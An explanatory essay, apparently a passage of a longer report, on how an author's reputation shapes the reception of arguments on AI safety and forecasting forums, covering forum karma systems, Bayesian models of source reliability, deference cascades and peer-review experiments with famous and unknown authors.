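# How author reputation shapes the reception of arguments in AI safety and forecasting communities

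## What a reputation effect is and how it is measured

A reputation effect is the difference in how readers receive the same argument when it appears under different names. Much of the debate over the risks of advanced AI, and over how soon it will arrive, happens on a few public websites. Researchers, students and amateurs post there under real or invented names, and readers usually see the name before the text. Suppose a two-page critique shows that a published method for detecting when a language model is lying worked only because its training and test examples shared the same sentence patterns. A researcher with ten years of respected papers posts it, and it receives sixty votes and several long replies. If it had been posted that same day from an account created that morning, it would have received four votes and no replies.

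The case and its numbers are fictional, and nobody appears to have tried such a test on an AI safety forum. The nearest real attempt was on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers where Jon Skeet was already among the best-known contributors. *Farewell Daisy Shipton* (Skeet, 2018) describes how Skeet opened a second account there with a woman's name, no picture and a one-line profile. Skeet posted the usual kind of material from it until it had about 12,000 reputation points. Only one person wrote to ask whether the two accounts belonged to the same author.

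This measurement has obvious flaws. Daisy Shipton's answers were not the same as Jon Skeet's. Her account also differed from his in both gender and history, and a commenter suggested that Skeet should have opened a third account under a name like "Eric Johnson" for comparison. Skeet never published results. Some years later, a short reply under the post reported no "absolutely blatant sexism" and warned against concluding much from that.

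### The terms

A reputation effect is the difference in how readers receive the same text when its apparent author changes. The effect isn't necessarily a mistake. If a researcher's last ten critiques held up, it may be sensible to read the eleventh before a stranger's first. Reputational bias is the part of the effect that the author's record, taken as evidence, doesn't justify. An experiment can measure the effect fairly directly, but measuring the bias also requires judging how much the record is worth as evidence, and people usually dispute that judgement.

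Status means standing in a community, whether it comes from prizes, a job at a well-known laboratory, followers, past work or anything else. A credential is a formal mark of competence, such as a degree, a post or an official title. A track record is a scored history of past forecasts or claims. People often have some of these without the others. For example, a professor with a credential has no track record if they have never made a checkable prediction, while a forecaster known only by a username may have a superb track record but no visible credential. Either may have high status. Deference is adopting a view because of who holds it, without judging the reasons.

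Authors can also hide their identity to different degrees. A pseudonym is a lasting invented name that can build its own reputation. When authors are fully anonymous, readers have no way to connect one text with another. *The Ethics of Posting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, adds the burner account, which someone opens for a single purpose and then abandons. Its example of a nameless author is a contributor to the message board 4chan who solved an open problem in combinatorics. Mathematicians accepted the proof and published it with credit to "Anonymous 4chan poster". Many respected authors on AI safety and forecasting forums have written under pseudonyms for years, so an "unknown" author is best understood as one without a history, whether or not the name is real.

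### The forums and forecasting platforms

LessWrong is a forum about human reasoning and, increasingly, AI. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, TurnTrout complained that the site shows the author's name in bold, then the comment's karma, then an agreement score, before the text itself. A setting lets readers hide names. Karma is the running total of votes on a post, comment or user, and votes from users with a lot of karma count for more. According to LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, staff review every new user's first post or comment before it goes live. The site keeps a public log of rejections, and one of the stock reasons in it is that LessWrong "has a particularly high bar for content from new users".

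The AI Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018, shares LessWrong's software but is much more selective. According to its *Welcome & FAQ!*, written in 2021, about 50 to 100 members could post without review. Everyone else submitted to a review queue, or posted on LessWrong and hoped that a member would promote the piece. Doing alignment research professionally did not guarantee membership. In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student working on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, reports applying twice in 2020 and getting no answer. The student wrote a post with a member, who published it from their own account, and the student could not reply to comments on it. Because the forum is selective, readers can infer something about an author's standing from the fact that a post appears there.

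The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and that counts AI safety among its main causes. Users don't need karma to post there. Readers vote separately on whether they appreciate a comment and whether they agree with it, as they do on LessWrong, and only appreciation votes add to the author's karma. In July the EA Forum (2026) began automatically labelling posts by how much of the text a detector attributes to AI, with "Partly AI-written" as the lowest label. Since early 2026, LessWrong has required authors to put AI-written text in marked blocks, and it allows first-time users almost none.

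Forecasting platforms instead show how accurate users' forecasts have been. On Metaculus, users assign probabilities to questions such as whether an event will happen by a certain date, and the site scores them once the answer is known. A forecasting tournament does the same for a set of questions on one theme, often with cash prizes. Metaculus' *FAQ* says these scores measure skill better as forecasts accumulate. On the RAND Forecasting Initiative's platform, a user's profile lists a relative Brier score alongside the number of forecasts, upvotes and badges. A Brier score is the average squared distance between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better, and the relative version compares a user with other forecasters.

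Such a profile can mix a track record with measures of popularity. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* lists medals for accuracy and a medal for comments, which depends on how many upvotes a user's comments attract. Gold goes to the top 1% in each category, so a reader who notices only the gold may mistake popularity for accuracy. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance*, an essay on the EA Forum, gives a reason for the mixture. If only rank by accuracy counted, forecasters would do better to keep their evidence to themselves.

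### Where a name can act

An author's name can determine whether anyone reads the text at all. In the replies to TurnTrout, one LessWrong user estimated that they read perhaps 10% of what they scroll past, and argued that readers need some signal of quality before they start. A member of the site's team called the username "maybe the most important quality signal". *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum* describes how this affects newcomers. Its author, who visits that forum daily, wants to give them a chance, but says that long, complicated posts by brand-new users that have no upvotes yet are mostly AI-written and a waste of time to read. The two-page critique from the opening example would largely fit that description.

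An author's name can change how good a text seems to someone already reading it. Readers may see an odd step in the argument as a deliberate simplification if the author is famous, but as a blunder if the author is new. The effect does not always favour famous authors. One LessWrong reader replied to TurnTrout that high karma on a post gives people a motive to look harder for a serious flaw, since finding one there earns more credit. That remark was about karma, not names, but readers might well treat a celebrated author's work the same way.

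Admiring the text is different from being persuaded by it. A reader can admire a critique and still trust the method it attacks. Another can come to doubt the method because the researcher does, while barely considering the chart.

A vote count combines all of this into one number. Suppose 2,000 people see the title of the imaginary critique. Under the known name, 600 open it and a tenth of them vote for it, giving it sixty votes. The new account's four votes could have come about in very different ways. Perhaps only 40 people opened the post and a tenth of them voted for it, in which case readers judged the text as they did under the known name, and the whole difference arose before they clicked. Or perhaps 600 people opened it and fewer than one in a hundred voted for it. The sixty votes also don't show that anyone changed their mind, because all sixty may have come from people who already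 distrusted the method.

Real karma totals are even harder to interpret. The EA Forum ranks newer posts and posts with more karma higher on its front page, so early votes bring readers, who bring more votes. People also look at the total before they vote. In *Do you vote based on what you think total karma should be*, the poster admits to voting mostly that way on LessWrong. In *How should EA Forum readers vote on comments posts tags*, a user reasons that if two posts are equally valuable, one at 20 karma needs an upvote more than one at 200. Such habits could shrink a reputation effect in the totals without changing how much reputation affects readers' judgments. Lizka and Ben, who worked on the EA Forum, at one point considered renaming its "Top" sorting to show more clearly "what karma actually measures".

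Agreement votes help a little, but they include votes from people who already agreed. Metaculus comes closer to measuring whether a comment changed a reader's belief. In August 2024, christian (2023) announced a "Changed my mind" button in *christian's Quick takes*, a running thread of news about the platform. On yes-or-no questions, the button lets readers revise their forecast directly from the comment that moved them. Metaculus now ranks its comments of the week by upvotes (40%), "change my mind" votes (40%) and votes on the key factors that a comment names (20%). A click may not mean that the comment persuaded the reader, since the announcement's examples include a comment "so clearly wrong" that the reader moves the other way.

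### The fixed-text design

In a fixed-text design, an experimenter isolates the effect of the author's name by giving every reader the same text and varying only the stated author. The experimenter assigns the versions at random, so the groups of readers differ only by chance, and these differences even out with enough readers. Each person sees only one version, because anyone who saw both would guess the purpose. The experimenter can then measure the name's effect at different stages by counting how many people open the text after seeing its title and author, by having everyone read and rate it, or by asking readers for a probability before and after they read it.

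It is tempting to skip this trouble and compare the karma of famous and unknown authors, since the data lie in the open. The difficulty is easy to write down. Let R(text, name) be the average reception of a text under a name, let A be a post that a known author wrote, and let B be a newcomer's post. The public record contains only R(A, known) and R(B, new), and the difference between them has two parts:

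R(A, known) − R(B, new) = (R(A, known) − R(A, new)) + (R(A, new) − R(B, new))

The first bracket on the right is the reputation effect. The second is the difference between the texts, which is very likely large. Known authors have had practice, colleagues read their drafts, and some became known because they write good posts. Both brackets contain R(A, new), which is how the famous author's post would have been received under a new name. Nobody has observed that, so more data of the same kind would not separate the two brackets.

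One partial fix would be to have raters who cannot see the names score the quality of each post, then compare karma among posts with equal scores, although such scores are rough and may miss what the voters cared about. *[Meta] anonymous merit or public status* proposes hiding all authors on LessWrong for some weeks and checking whether their posts still earn similar votes. This would compare each author's votes with and without their name shown, but the posts would be different, and a commenter noted that the number of views would have to be taken into account.

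Another reply to that proposal raises a problem that also applies to the fixed-text design. Many posts continue a series or a long conversation, and readers need the author's earlier work to evaluate them. Putting a stranger's name on the fourth part of someone's argument makes the text itself harder to understand. The design works best on pieces that stand alone and that either author could plausibly have written.

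Comparing a known name with a new one also doesn't show whether the known author gains or the newcomer loses. Suppose readers rate the critique 8 out of 10 under the known name and 5 under the new one. If readers who see no name also give it a 5, the known name raises the rating by three points and the new name has no effect. If they give it an 8, the whole gap comes from the new name lowering the rating. Only in the second case would newcomers gain by leaving their names off. The best experiments therefore include an anonymous condition, as one on peer review did with a paper co-written by a Nobel laureate.

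Whether the anonymous condition is neutral depends on the setting. When a journal hides every author's name, readers can infer nothing from a missing one. On the EA Forum, where most people use their name or a steady pseudonym, a burner account already makes some readers wary, so they may rate an argument lower because its author is anonymous.

### The evidence and its distance from these communities

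Most fixed-text experiments come from academic peer review, where the readers are experts and the texts are long and technical, like arguments about AI safety. But reviewers have usually agreed to read the whole manuscript, so these experiments show more about how reputation affects ratings than about how it affects who gets read. In field experiments on general discussion sites, researchers hide or show names on live comments and observe how people actually scroll and vote, though the readers are the general public and the topics are mostly everyday ones. Machine-learning conferences are closer to AI safety in subject, and people who work on AI safety submit papers to them. Their records allow comparisons between single-blind review, in which reviewers see the authors' names, and double-blind review, in which they do not. Forecasting research bears most directly on belief, since it can measure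 how far people shift their views towards those of someone with a good record or an impressive title. Some recent experiments use AI systems as reviewers, and it is unclear how closely their reactions resemble those of people.

The evidence from AI safety forums consists of vote counts, surveys, reports of individual cases and a small randomised test. In that test, Gwern, a long-standing pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, flipped a coin after publishing each new post to decide whether a second account would comment "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" beneath it. Since the coin didn't change the name on the post, the test measured how readers follow an early reaction and didn't directly measure the effect of reputation. No published experiment seems to have put different names on the same AI safety argument and asked members of the field to rate it. Part of the reason may be practical. When a reader suggested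 a randomised test of TurnTrout's proposal, someone who had spent hundreds of hours on such tests replied that they had "basically never learned anything useful from them". Planting one critique under several names would also mean deceiving the readers.

The older experiments are also dated. Their unknown author was presumably a person readers had not heard of. In 2026, a new account on the EA Forum also makes readers suspect that an AI wrote the text, and a penalty for unknown authors measured ten years ago does not include the effect of that suspicion.

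## Theory: when an author's name is evidence about an argument

Readers who distrust a long post from a new account may be right about most such posts. If so, the name is evidence, and readers who ignored it would make more mistakes. Readers can use Bayesian probability theory to calculate how much a name should count before they read the text, and how much it should still count afterwards.

### A worked example

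Suppose that on some forum 20% of critiques by unknown authors are sound, compared with 60% of those by a certain established author. A reader who has seen only the byline should start from those figures. The reader then does a ten-minute check that passes 80% of sound critiques and 30% of unsound ones.

Of 100 critiques by unknown authors, 20 are sound and 80 are unsound. If 16 of the sound ones and 24 of the unsound ones pass, 40% of those that pass are sound. For the established author, 48 sound critiques and 12 unsound ones pass, so 80% of those that pass are sound. If the reader instead spends an afternoon on a careful check, which passes 95% of sound critiques and 5% of unsound ones, these figures rise to about 83% for unknown authors and 97% for the established author.

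| What the reader has to go on | Unknown author | Established author | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 20% | 60% | 40 |
| A pass on the quick check | 40% | 80% | 40 |
| A fail on the quick check | 7% | 30% | 23 |
| A pass on the careful check | 83% | 97% | 14 |
| A fail on the careful check | 1% | 7% | 6 |

Passing the quick check leaves the gap in probability between the two authors' critiques unchanged. The unknown author's critique starts with odds of 1 to 4 of being sound, and the established author's starts with odds of 3 to 2, which are six times as high. Passing a check multiplies both odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often sound critiques pass than unsound ones. This ratio is about 2.7 for the quick check and 19 for the careful one. The established author's odds remain six times as high after either check, but after the careful check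 the odds are 4.75 to 1 and 28.5 to 1, so both critiques are probably sound and the difference in probability is small. A very mild check could widen the gap slightly, to about 42 percentage points. A justified reputation effect should therefore shrink with scrutiny only when the scrutiny comes close to settling whether the critique is sound.

The table also shows that an author's reputation shouldn't always outweigh the result of the quick check. An established author's critique that fails the check has a 30% chance of being sound, compared with 40% for a stranger's critique that passes.

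### How far to trust a source

Nobody hands the reader a figure like 60%. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), model a reader who has to work out how reliable a source is while also working out whether the source's claim is true. In the simplest version, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable one might as well be flipping a coin. Let h be the probability the reader gives the claim beforehand, and r the probability that the source is reliable. Once the source has asserted the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

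P(claim is true) = h(r + (1 − r)/2) / (hr + (1 − r)/2)

P(source is reliable) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)/2)

If a reader thinks a claim is 30% likely to be true and its source 60% likely to be reliable, hearing the source assert the claim raises belief in it to 63% and lowers trust in the source to 47%. Trust falls whenever the claim's probability is lower than the chance that an uninformed source would assert it, which is one half in this example. That comparison matters more than how improbable the claim is in absolute terms. As *Low prior probability and witness reliability* points out, any particular result of a fair lottery is very improbable, yet a witness shouldn't lose credibility just for reporting the winning number.

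A critic who announces that a respected method doesn't work therefore loses some of readers' trust before anyone has checked the claim, because most readers think it unlikely. The source that started at 60% fell to 47% after making such a claim, while an author whom readers already consider 90% likely to be reliable falls only to 84%. If a second, independent source that also started at 60% makes the same claim, trust in the first recovers from 47% to 65%, and a third such source raises it to 72%.

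Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people reason this way. Their participants' trust followed the U-shape, falling after one surprising report and rising as others agreed. It fell again when participants learned that the sources had all attended the same poor school. By the same reasoning, three critics who trained in one research group or relied on the same dataset should restore less trust in each other than three critics with no such connection would.

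A critique usually offers more than a bare assertion. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) extends the Bayesian treatment to evidence that a source passes on. The quality of the evidence and the reliability of the source then multiply rather than add, which limits how much a report can raise belief. Suppose a claim starts at 50%, and the source is 60% likely to be reliable and otherwise no better than a coin flip. Even if the source reports evidence that would settle the question, belief can't go above 80%, because the report might be worthless.

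Hahn and colleagues tested this in two experiments. In the first, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues and rated how convinced the listener should be. In one dialogue, a speaker called a drug safe because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. The speaker had read this in either the journal *Science* or a circular email. Both the better source and the larger number of experiments raised the ratings, and the source made more difference when the evidence was strong. This is the opposite of the shrinkage in the worked example, but the students never saw the fifty experiments, which the email's writer could have made up.

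In the second experiment, 120 Cardiff undergraduates said how strongly they believed an energy drink would give them energy, before and after reading a message from a consumer watchdog or a spam email. When the message consisted of testimonials from athletes, the watchdog's version changed their beliefs significantly more than the spam email did. When it gave the drink's ingredients and test results, the source made no significant difference, which looks more like shrinkage. But with only 20 students in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and these students couldn't verify the test results either.

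### Does a good argument make its author irrelevant?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, took the idea further in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each say something surprising about rocks, and a sensible listener believes the geologist. Then both present full technical cases that are equally good, with references that check out. If the listener can follow them, the geologist now has at best a minor advantage. But when one speaker has a strong argument and the other a weak one, learning that they have the same credentials doesn't reduce the stronger argument's advantage.

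"Screening off" is a term from probability theory, and Yudkowsky explains it with a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on for a tenth of the night, and the pavement is slippery 90% of the time that it runs. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Yudkowsky draws the same kind of chain for arguments. The truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments lead experts to believe it. Once the reader knows the argument, the expert's belief adds nothing:

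P(true | argument, expert) = P(true | argument)

In the worked example, this corresponds to a check that passes every sound critique and no unsound ones. A critique that passed would then have a 100% chance of being sound whichever author wrote it, so the name would add no information. With any weaker check, the name would still be some evidence. Yudkowsky accepts this, noting that an experienced authority is more likely to know of counterevidence and may judge a step by intuitions that take thirty years to acquire. Yudkowsky would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from Yudkowsky. But Yudkowsky also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and in that case the algebra was enough to show who was right.

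The equation fails whenever the author's belief rests on something that isn't in the text. In the imaginary critique of a lie-detection method, for example, the author might post a chart but not the test examples behind it. Readers must then take the chart on trust, and the ceiling on reported evidence applies. Releasing the examples and the code lets a stranger check that part of the argument.

Selective reporting is harder to see. Suppose the method under attack is fine, but a critic can run twenty variations of a test, each with a 5% chance of producing a damning chart by luck. The chance of getting at least one such chart is about 64%. A careful reader who sees only that chart may think that unsound critiques pass this check 5% of the time, when the actual rate is 64%. The unknown author's critique then deserves about a 27% chance of being sound, rather than 83%. If the reader has good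 reason to believe that the established author reports every test, that author's critique stays at 97%, which leaves a gap of 70 points even after careful reading. This gap would be justified, though a full log of the tests would remove most of it.

A long proof may be too much to check even when every step is on the page. A reader who would catch 95% of unsound two-page critiques might catch only 70% of unsound sixty-page ones. The reader is then in the same position as with the quick check, where the established name makes a difference of 40 points. If a computer has verified a formal proof, the reader doesn't need the author's name as evidence that the proof is sound, as long as the formal statement matches the claim in the text.

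An author's good reputation can also make an argument less convincing if the author leaves out points they would be expected to make. Hahn and colleagues discuss a reference letter that says only that James is punctual and polite. The letter is damning if the referee would know about James's academic ability, but means little otherwise. Likewise, a weak critique by a leading specialist may suggest that no better objection exists, while the same critique by a newcomer suggests only that the newcomer hasn't found one.

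### The case for epistemic modesty

All of this assumes that readers know how good their own checks of an argument are. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, argues that people usually overrate their own judgment. Lewis thinks a person's belief in almost any claim should follow the balance of opinion among people at least as well placed to judge it, and that the person's own conviction should count no more than that of one other equally competent judge.

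The argument starts with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have shared all their evidence. Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% confident. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over many such disagreements would be more accurate than if they always sided with one of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider needs to know, so they should say 60% too. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because the leaves look convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since they already went into his 80%. When one person is an expert and the other an amateur, averaging gives the amateur too much weight. Lewis compares the amateur to a sundial and the expert to an atomic clock, whose reading nobody should adjust towards the sundial's.

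Lewis's essay therefore contains a reply to screening off. The principle may hold for a reader who fully understands an argument, but feeling that one understands it is poor evidence that one does. Lewis's example is a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must hurt the workers it is meant to help. Economists know that argument too but remain divided, and they probably also know things the student doesn't. In terms of the worked example, the student has made the quick check but believes it was the careful one. If the author is unknown, the student's figure is 83% when it should be 40%.

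Yudkowsky and Lewis disagree mainly about how often readers can tell a careful check from a quick one, so they could agree on every equation here and still disagree about a particular reader. Lewis suggests that anyone who thinks they have found something the experts missed should publish it and see how many experts change their minds. But this test requires experts to read an unknown author's work, and getting read is often a newcomer's main problem.

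Modesty has its own problems, several of which Lewis concedes. The reader must first decide who the experts are, which takes some knowledge of the subject. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that a vastly more powerful bomb was coming, while Manhattan Project physicists knew otherwise. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept modesty as strong as Lewis's, so a modest person should arguably defer to them and abandon it. Also, if everyone in a community deferred, the community would discover nothing.

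To address that last problem, Lewis suggests keeping two credences. A person's credence "by my lights" comes from their own reading of the evidence, while their credence "all things considered" also takes other people's views into account. The second should guide decisions, but the first is usually more useful to publish. The same advice applies to forum voting if votes are meant to pool independent judgements. A reader might privately trust the famous author's conclusion and still vote only on the reasoning given.

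Modesty also doesn't support deferring to whoever is most prominent locally. Lewis accuses the effective altruism and rationalist communities of ignoring outside experts while showing "fawning obeisance" to a few "thought leaders" of their own. A celebrated forum author is at most one of the many members of an idealised expert consensus.

### How weighting turns into bias

The worked example uses the name once, to set the starting probability. Bias often enters when the name also affects how the reader checks the argument. Hahn and colleagues note earlier work on the psychology of persuasion suggesting that a source can shape how people interpret an ambiguous argument. Suppose the reader is lenient with the established author, passing 90% of sound critiques and 60% of unsound ones, and harsh with unknown authors, passing 60% and 10%. Unaware of this, the reader still believes that a critique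 that passes has an 80% chance of being sound if it comes from the established author and a 40% chance if it comes from an unknown one. The correct figures are now 69% and 60%, because passing the harsher check is stronger evidence that a critique is sound. The reader therefore believes the gap is 40 points when it is 9. The harsh check also rejects 40% of unknown authors' sound critiques, twice as many as the even-handed check.

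Readers can also count the same signal more than once. The established author's name multiplies the odds by six compared with an unknown name. If a reader then sees high karma and multiplies by six again, they reach 90% before reading the post, even though most of the votes came from people reacting to the name. On LessWrong, readers could count the signal a third time if the post also appears on the Alignment Forum, since that partly reflects the author's standing too.

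The same thing happens when people publish opinions that already include deference. Lewis extends the oak example with Charlie, whose own estimate is 40%. The average of the three private views is about 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam, Charlie averages 80%, 60% and his own 40% to get 60%, counting Adam's view one and a half times.

When several people repeat a forecast they adopted from one person, readers may mistake it for several independent forecasts. Some people who forecast AI try to prevent this. Replying to Toby Ord's *Broad timelines*, an essay about uncertainty over when AI will transform the world, one commenter gave a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated in under five years. The commenter said this was close to their view before deferring to anyone, and that they were reporting that view "to avoid deference cascades". *When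 reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people who haven't formed their own view name the person whose view they have adopted.

Status can also come from the wrong field. Madsen and colleagues observe that a carpenter may know a lot about wood and nothing about neurosurgery. Relevance is harder to judge when the subjects are close. Lewis mentions astronomers who dismissed space travel. They agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration it would take, but had no special knowledge of whether anyone could build an engine to produce it. Similarly, someone who has trained large neural networks for years may be very good at judging a critique of a training method but no better than most people at judging a forecast about regulation. Even when an author has a forecasting record, how well it predicts later accuracy is an empirical question.

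The last source of bias is the reputation itself. In an information cascade, people who act one after another start copying those before them and ignore what they know themselves. Suppose readers decide in turn whether to follow a new author, and each has a private impression that is right 70% of the time and sees the earlier decisions. If the first two follow the author, the third should too, even with a bad impression, because two favourable decisions outweigh one unfavourable impression. The fourth reader learns nothing from the third's choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after. An author with a thousand followers may therefore have a reputation that rests on two people's impressions. If readers go by their own impression whenever the evidence is tied, the crowd ends up wrong about 16% of the time, however large it grows. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani,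 Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) reviews thirty years of research and describes cascades as a complete blockage of learning.

Partial deference causes a milder form of the same problem. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* simulated people guessing a cow's weight one at a time, with each guess a weighted average of the person's own observation and the crowd's average so far. The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. If everyone after the first person gives the crowd's average 90% of the weight, the first observation still makes up about 66% of the average after a hundred guesses, compared with 1% without deference. On LessWrong, votes from high-karma users count for more, so early approval also gives an author more influence over whom the site approves of next.

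### Signs that separate justified weighting from bias

The most direct test is whether the gap shrinks under scrutiny. A fixed-text experiment could use a critique that comes with its data, code and full log of tests. Some readers would estimate the probability that its main claim is true after seeing only the title and author, some after ten minutes with the text, and some after an afternoon. If the author's name raised estimates by 40 points at the start and still did so among competent readers who had spent the afternoon rerunning the analysis, that would be strong evidence of bias. The same result would be much weaker evidence if the data were missing, since careful readers might then have good reason to keep relying on the author.

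The test is more sensitive when it uses odds. If readers start by giving one author six times another's odds of being right because of the name, that ratio should stay near six or fall as they read. If it rises, they have counted the name twice, probably by checking the argument more leniently or more severely because of who wrote it. Even if the gap shrinks, that doesn't prove the original gap was fair. To establish that, someone has to compare the original gap with how often the author's past critiques held up, as assessed by judges who didn't know who wrote them.

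How much a name should count also depends on what readers are rating. A name can be evidence that an unseen dataset exists or that the author ran no unreported tests, but it is hardly evidence about whether one step of an argument follows from the previous one when both are on the page. If readers judge that step differently under different names, the name has changed how they read the text. Readers who weigh names properly should also rate a stranger's critique that passed a check above a famous author's critique that failed it, at least with numbers like those in the example.

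If the effect of an author's name is justified, it should also change with the author's record. It should weaken when the author moves to an unfamiliar subject and drop after a series of public mistakes. An unknown author whose critiques keep holding up should gain on the established one, whether or not anyone prominent has endorsed them. If the advantage instead changes with follower counts or a job title while the record stays the same, readers are probably responding to status.

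## Controlled experiments: the same text under different names

### A Nobel laureate and a junior co-author

In 2021 Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, two economists at Chapman University, submitted a paper to the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* as part of an experiment on its reviewers. They ran the experiment with the journal's editor, Stefan Palan, and three colleagues. Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Their paper argued that markets become unstable when people can resell what they buy, and it modeled the resulting price swings mathematically. Palan asked about 3,300 people to review it, compared with the two to four a journal normally asks.

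In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) varied the author's name in both the invitation email and the manuscript. The email, which included the abstract, named Smith, Inoua or nobody as corresponding author. Reviewers whose email gave no name then received a manuscript naming Smith, Inoua or nobody, while the others saw the same name again. No reviewer saw both names. The authors had not posted or presented the paper anywhere, so a web search for its title would not have identified them. The team assigned whole institutions to each version so that colleagues who discussed the paper would not discover the differences.

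At the first stage, researchers were more likely to agree to review when the email named the famous author, Smith. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named no author and 28.5% when it named the unknown author, Inoua. The difference between the last two figures could easily be chance.

The name on the manuscript had a much larger effect on what reviewers recommended:

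| Name in the email | Name on the manuscript | Reports | Reject | Accept or minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Smith | 102 | 23% | 59% |
| None | None | 110 | 48% | 24% |
| None | Inoua | 101 | 65% | 10% |
| Smith | Smith | 107 | 19% | 51% |
| Inoua | Inoua | 114 | 52% | 18% |

The first three rows give the cleanest comparison, because the name could not have affected who agreed to review. Reviewers recommended rejection about 26 percentage points less often when the paper carried Smith's name than when it was anonymous, and about 17 points more often when it carried Inoua's. These recommendations matter a good deal because the journal had published 93% of the papers it sent back for revision after a first round of review.

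Some of the gap could be reasonable. Few reviewers check every line of a mathematical paper, and a laureate may be less likely to have made a mistake in the parts they skip. But reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, and Smith's name raised the ratings on all of them, including whether the organisation, figures and tables were appropriate, which reviewers could see for themselves. When the paper carried Inoua's name, about a fifth of reviewers agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with just over a third when it carried no name and about three-fifths when it carried Smith's. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of a person affects how people judge everything that person produces.

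Even if reviewers give the name only the weight it deserves, an editor who then allows for the author's record will count it twice.

Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to read it rejected it 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who found out from the manuscript. The 52% rate isn't statistically significantly different from the 48% for the anonymous version. Perhaps people with little patience for unknown authors had already declined to review it. Similarly, forum readers who open a newcomer's post in spite of the name may be a friendlier audience than average. If so, newcomers who do get read may face less prejudice than the 65% figure suggests.

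Forum readers usually see the name at both stages, so the combined effect may be the most relevant one. About 17 of every hundred invitations that named Smith led to a report recommending something other than rejection, compared with 7 for Inoua. This advantage is large, but much smaller than the fifteenfold one in the imaginary critique of a lie-detection method. A forum could widen the initial gap, however, because readers see each other's votes and ignored posts move down the page, neither of which happens in peer review.

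The experiment used only one paper in one field, and it doesn't show whether reviewers overrated that paper under Smith's name or underrated it under Inoua's. Only 534 of the 3,299 researchers in the analysis submitted a report. Those who accepted the invitation learned before they saw the manuscript that their review would be part of a study of peer review, and about a fifth of them then declined. The rest didn't know what the study was testing, but they may still have been more careful than usual. Huber and colleagues also point out that Inoua is dark-skinned and Smith is light-skinned, so racial discrimination could explain part of the gap.

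Smith is also an extreme case because few people on an AI safety forum have the standing of a Nobel laureate, although a small community's best-known writers may seem as eminent to its members. Reviewers had nothing to gain by flattering Smith, since authors never learned who had reviewed them. People who comment under their own names on a famous researcher's post might think they have something to gain or lose.

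### Fabricated and resubmitted papers

Kanu Okike and colleagues had already tried a simpler version in medicine. They wrote a fake study of communication and safety during surgery and planted five subtle errors in it. According to HealthDay's *Reviewers more likely to accept single blind manuscripts* (2016), the supposed authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. The team sent the manuscript to reviewers for *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research*. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), the reviewers knew that a study would take place within the year and could opt out, but they didn't know this manuscript was part of it.

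In one experiment, 62 reviewers of the same paper saw the authors' names and 57 did not. Flemming reports in *Does author prestige influence peer review?* that 87% of those who saw the names recommended acceptance, against 68% of those who did not. Okike told Retraction Watch in *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) that reviewers who saw the names also gave scores about one point higher on a ten-point scale, a statistically significant difference in seven of eight categories.

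Both groups found the same number of errors, on average fewer than one of the five. The names might have changed how much reviewers liked the paper without making them read less carefully, but with so few errors found, a difference in care would be hard to detect. For a technical critique, the low detection rate may matter more than the comparison between groups. If expert reviewers overlook most subtle errors, their reading is closer to the quick check than to the careful one, and some reliance on the author's record is easier to defend.

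The surgical manuscript also described a study that nobody had carried out, with data that reviewers could not inspect. They had to trust that the study was real, and two eminent surgeons with reputations to protect might reasonably seem less likely to invent one.

Because Okike and colleagues included no unknown author, they could not measure whether being unknown puts an author at a disadvantage. Huber and colleagues add that hiding the names may have had its own effect, for example if reviewers are more critical when they can't see who wrote something. Okike also told Retraction Watch that several earlier randomised trials in medicine had found no bias when reviewers knew the authors' identities.

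The best-known experiment on unknown authors is Peters and Ceci's *Peer-review practices of psychological journals* (1982). They took twelve articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments, each from a different well-regarded journal. They replaced the names and affiliations with invented ones, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential", and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized the resubmissions, which left nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for what reviewers described as "serious methodological flaws".

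The result is striking but hard to interpret. Peters and Ceci changed the names and the institutions together, replacing real universities with invented institutions that did not sound academic. Huber and colleagues also suggest that the field may have moved on, so the work was no longer new. That objection fits poorly with the complaints about method, since standards of method are unlikely to have changed much in about two years.

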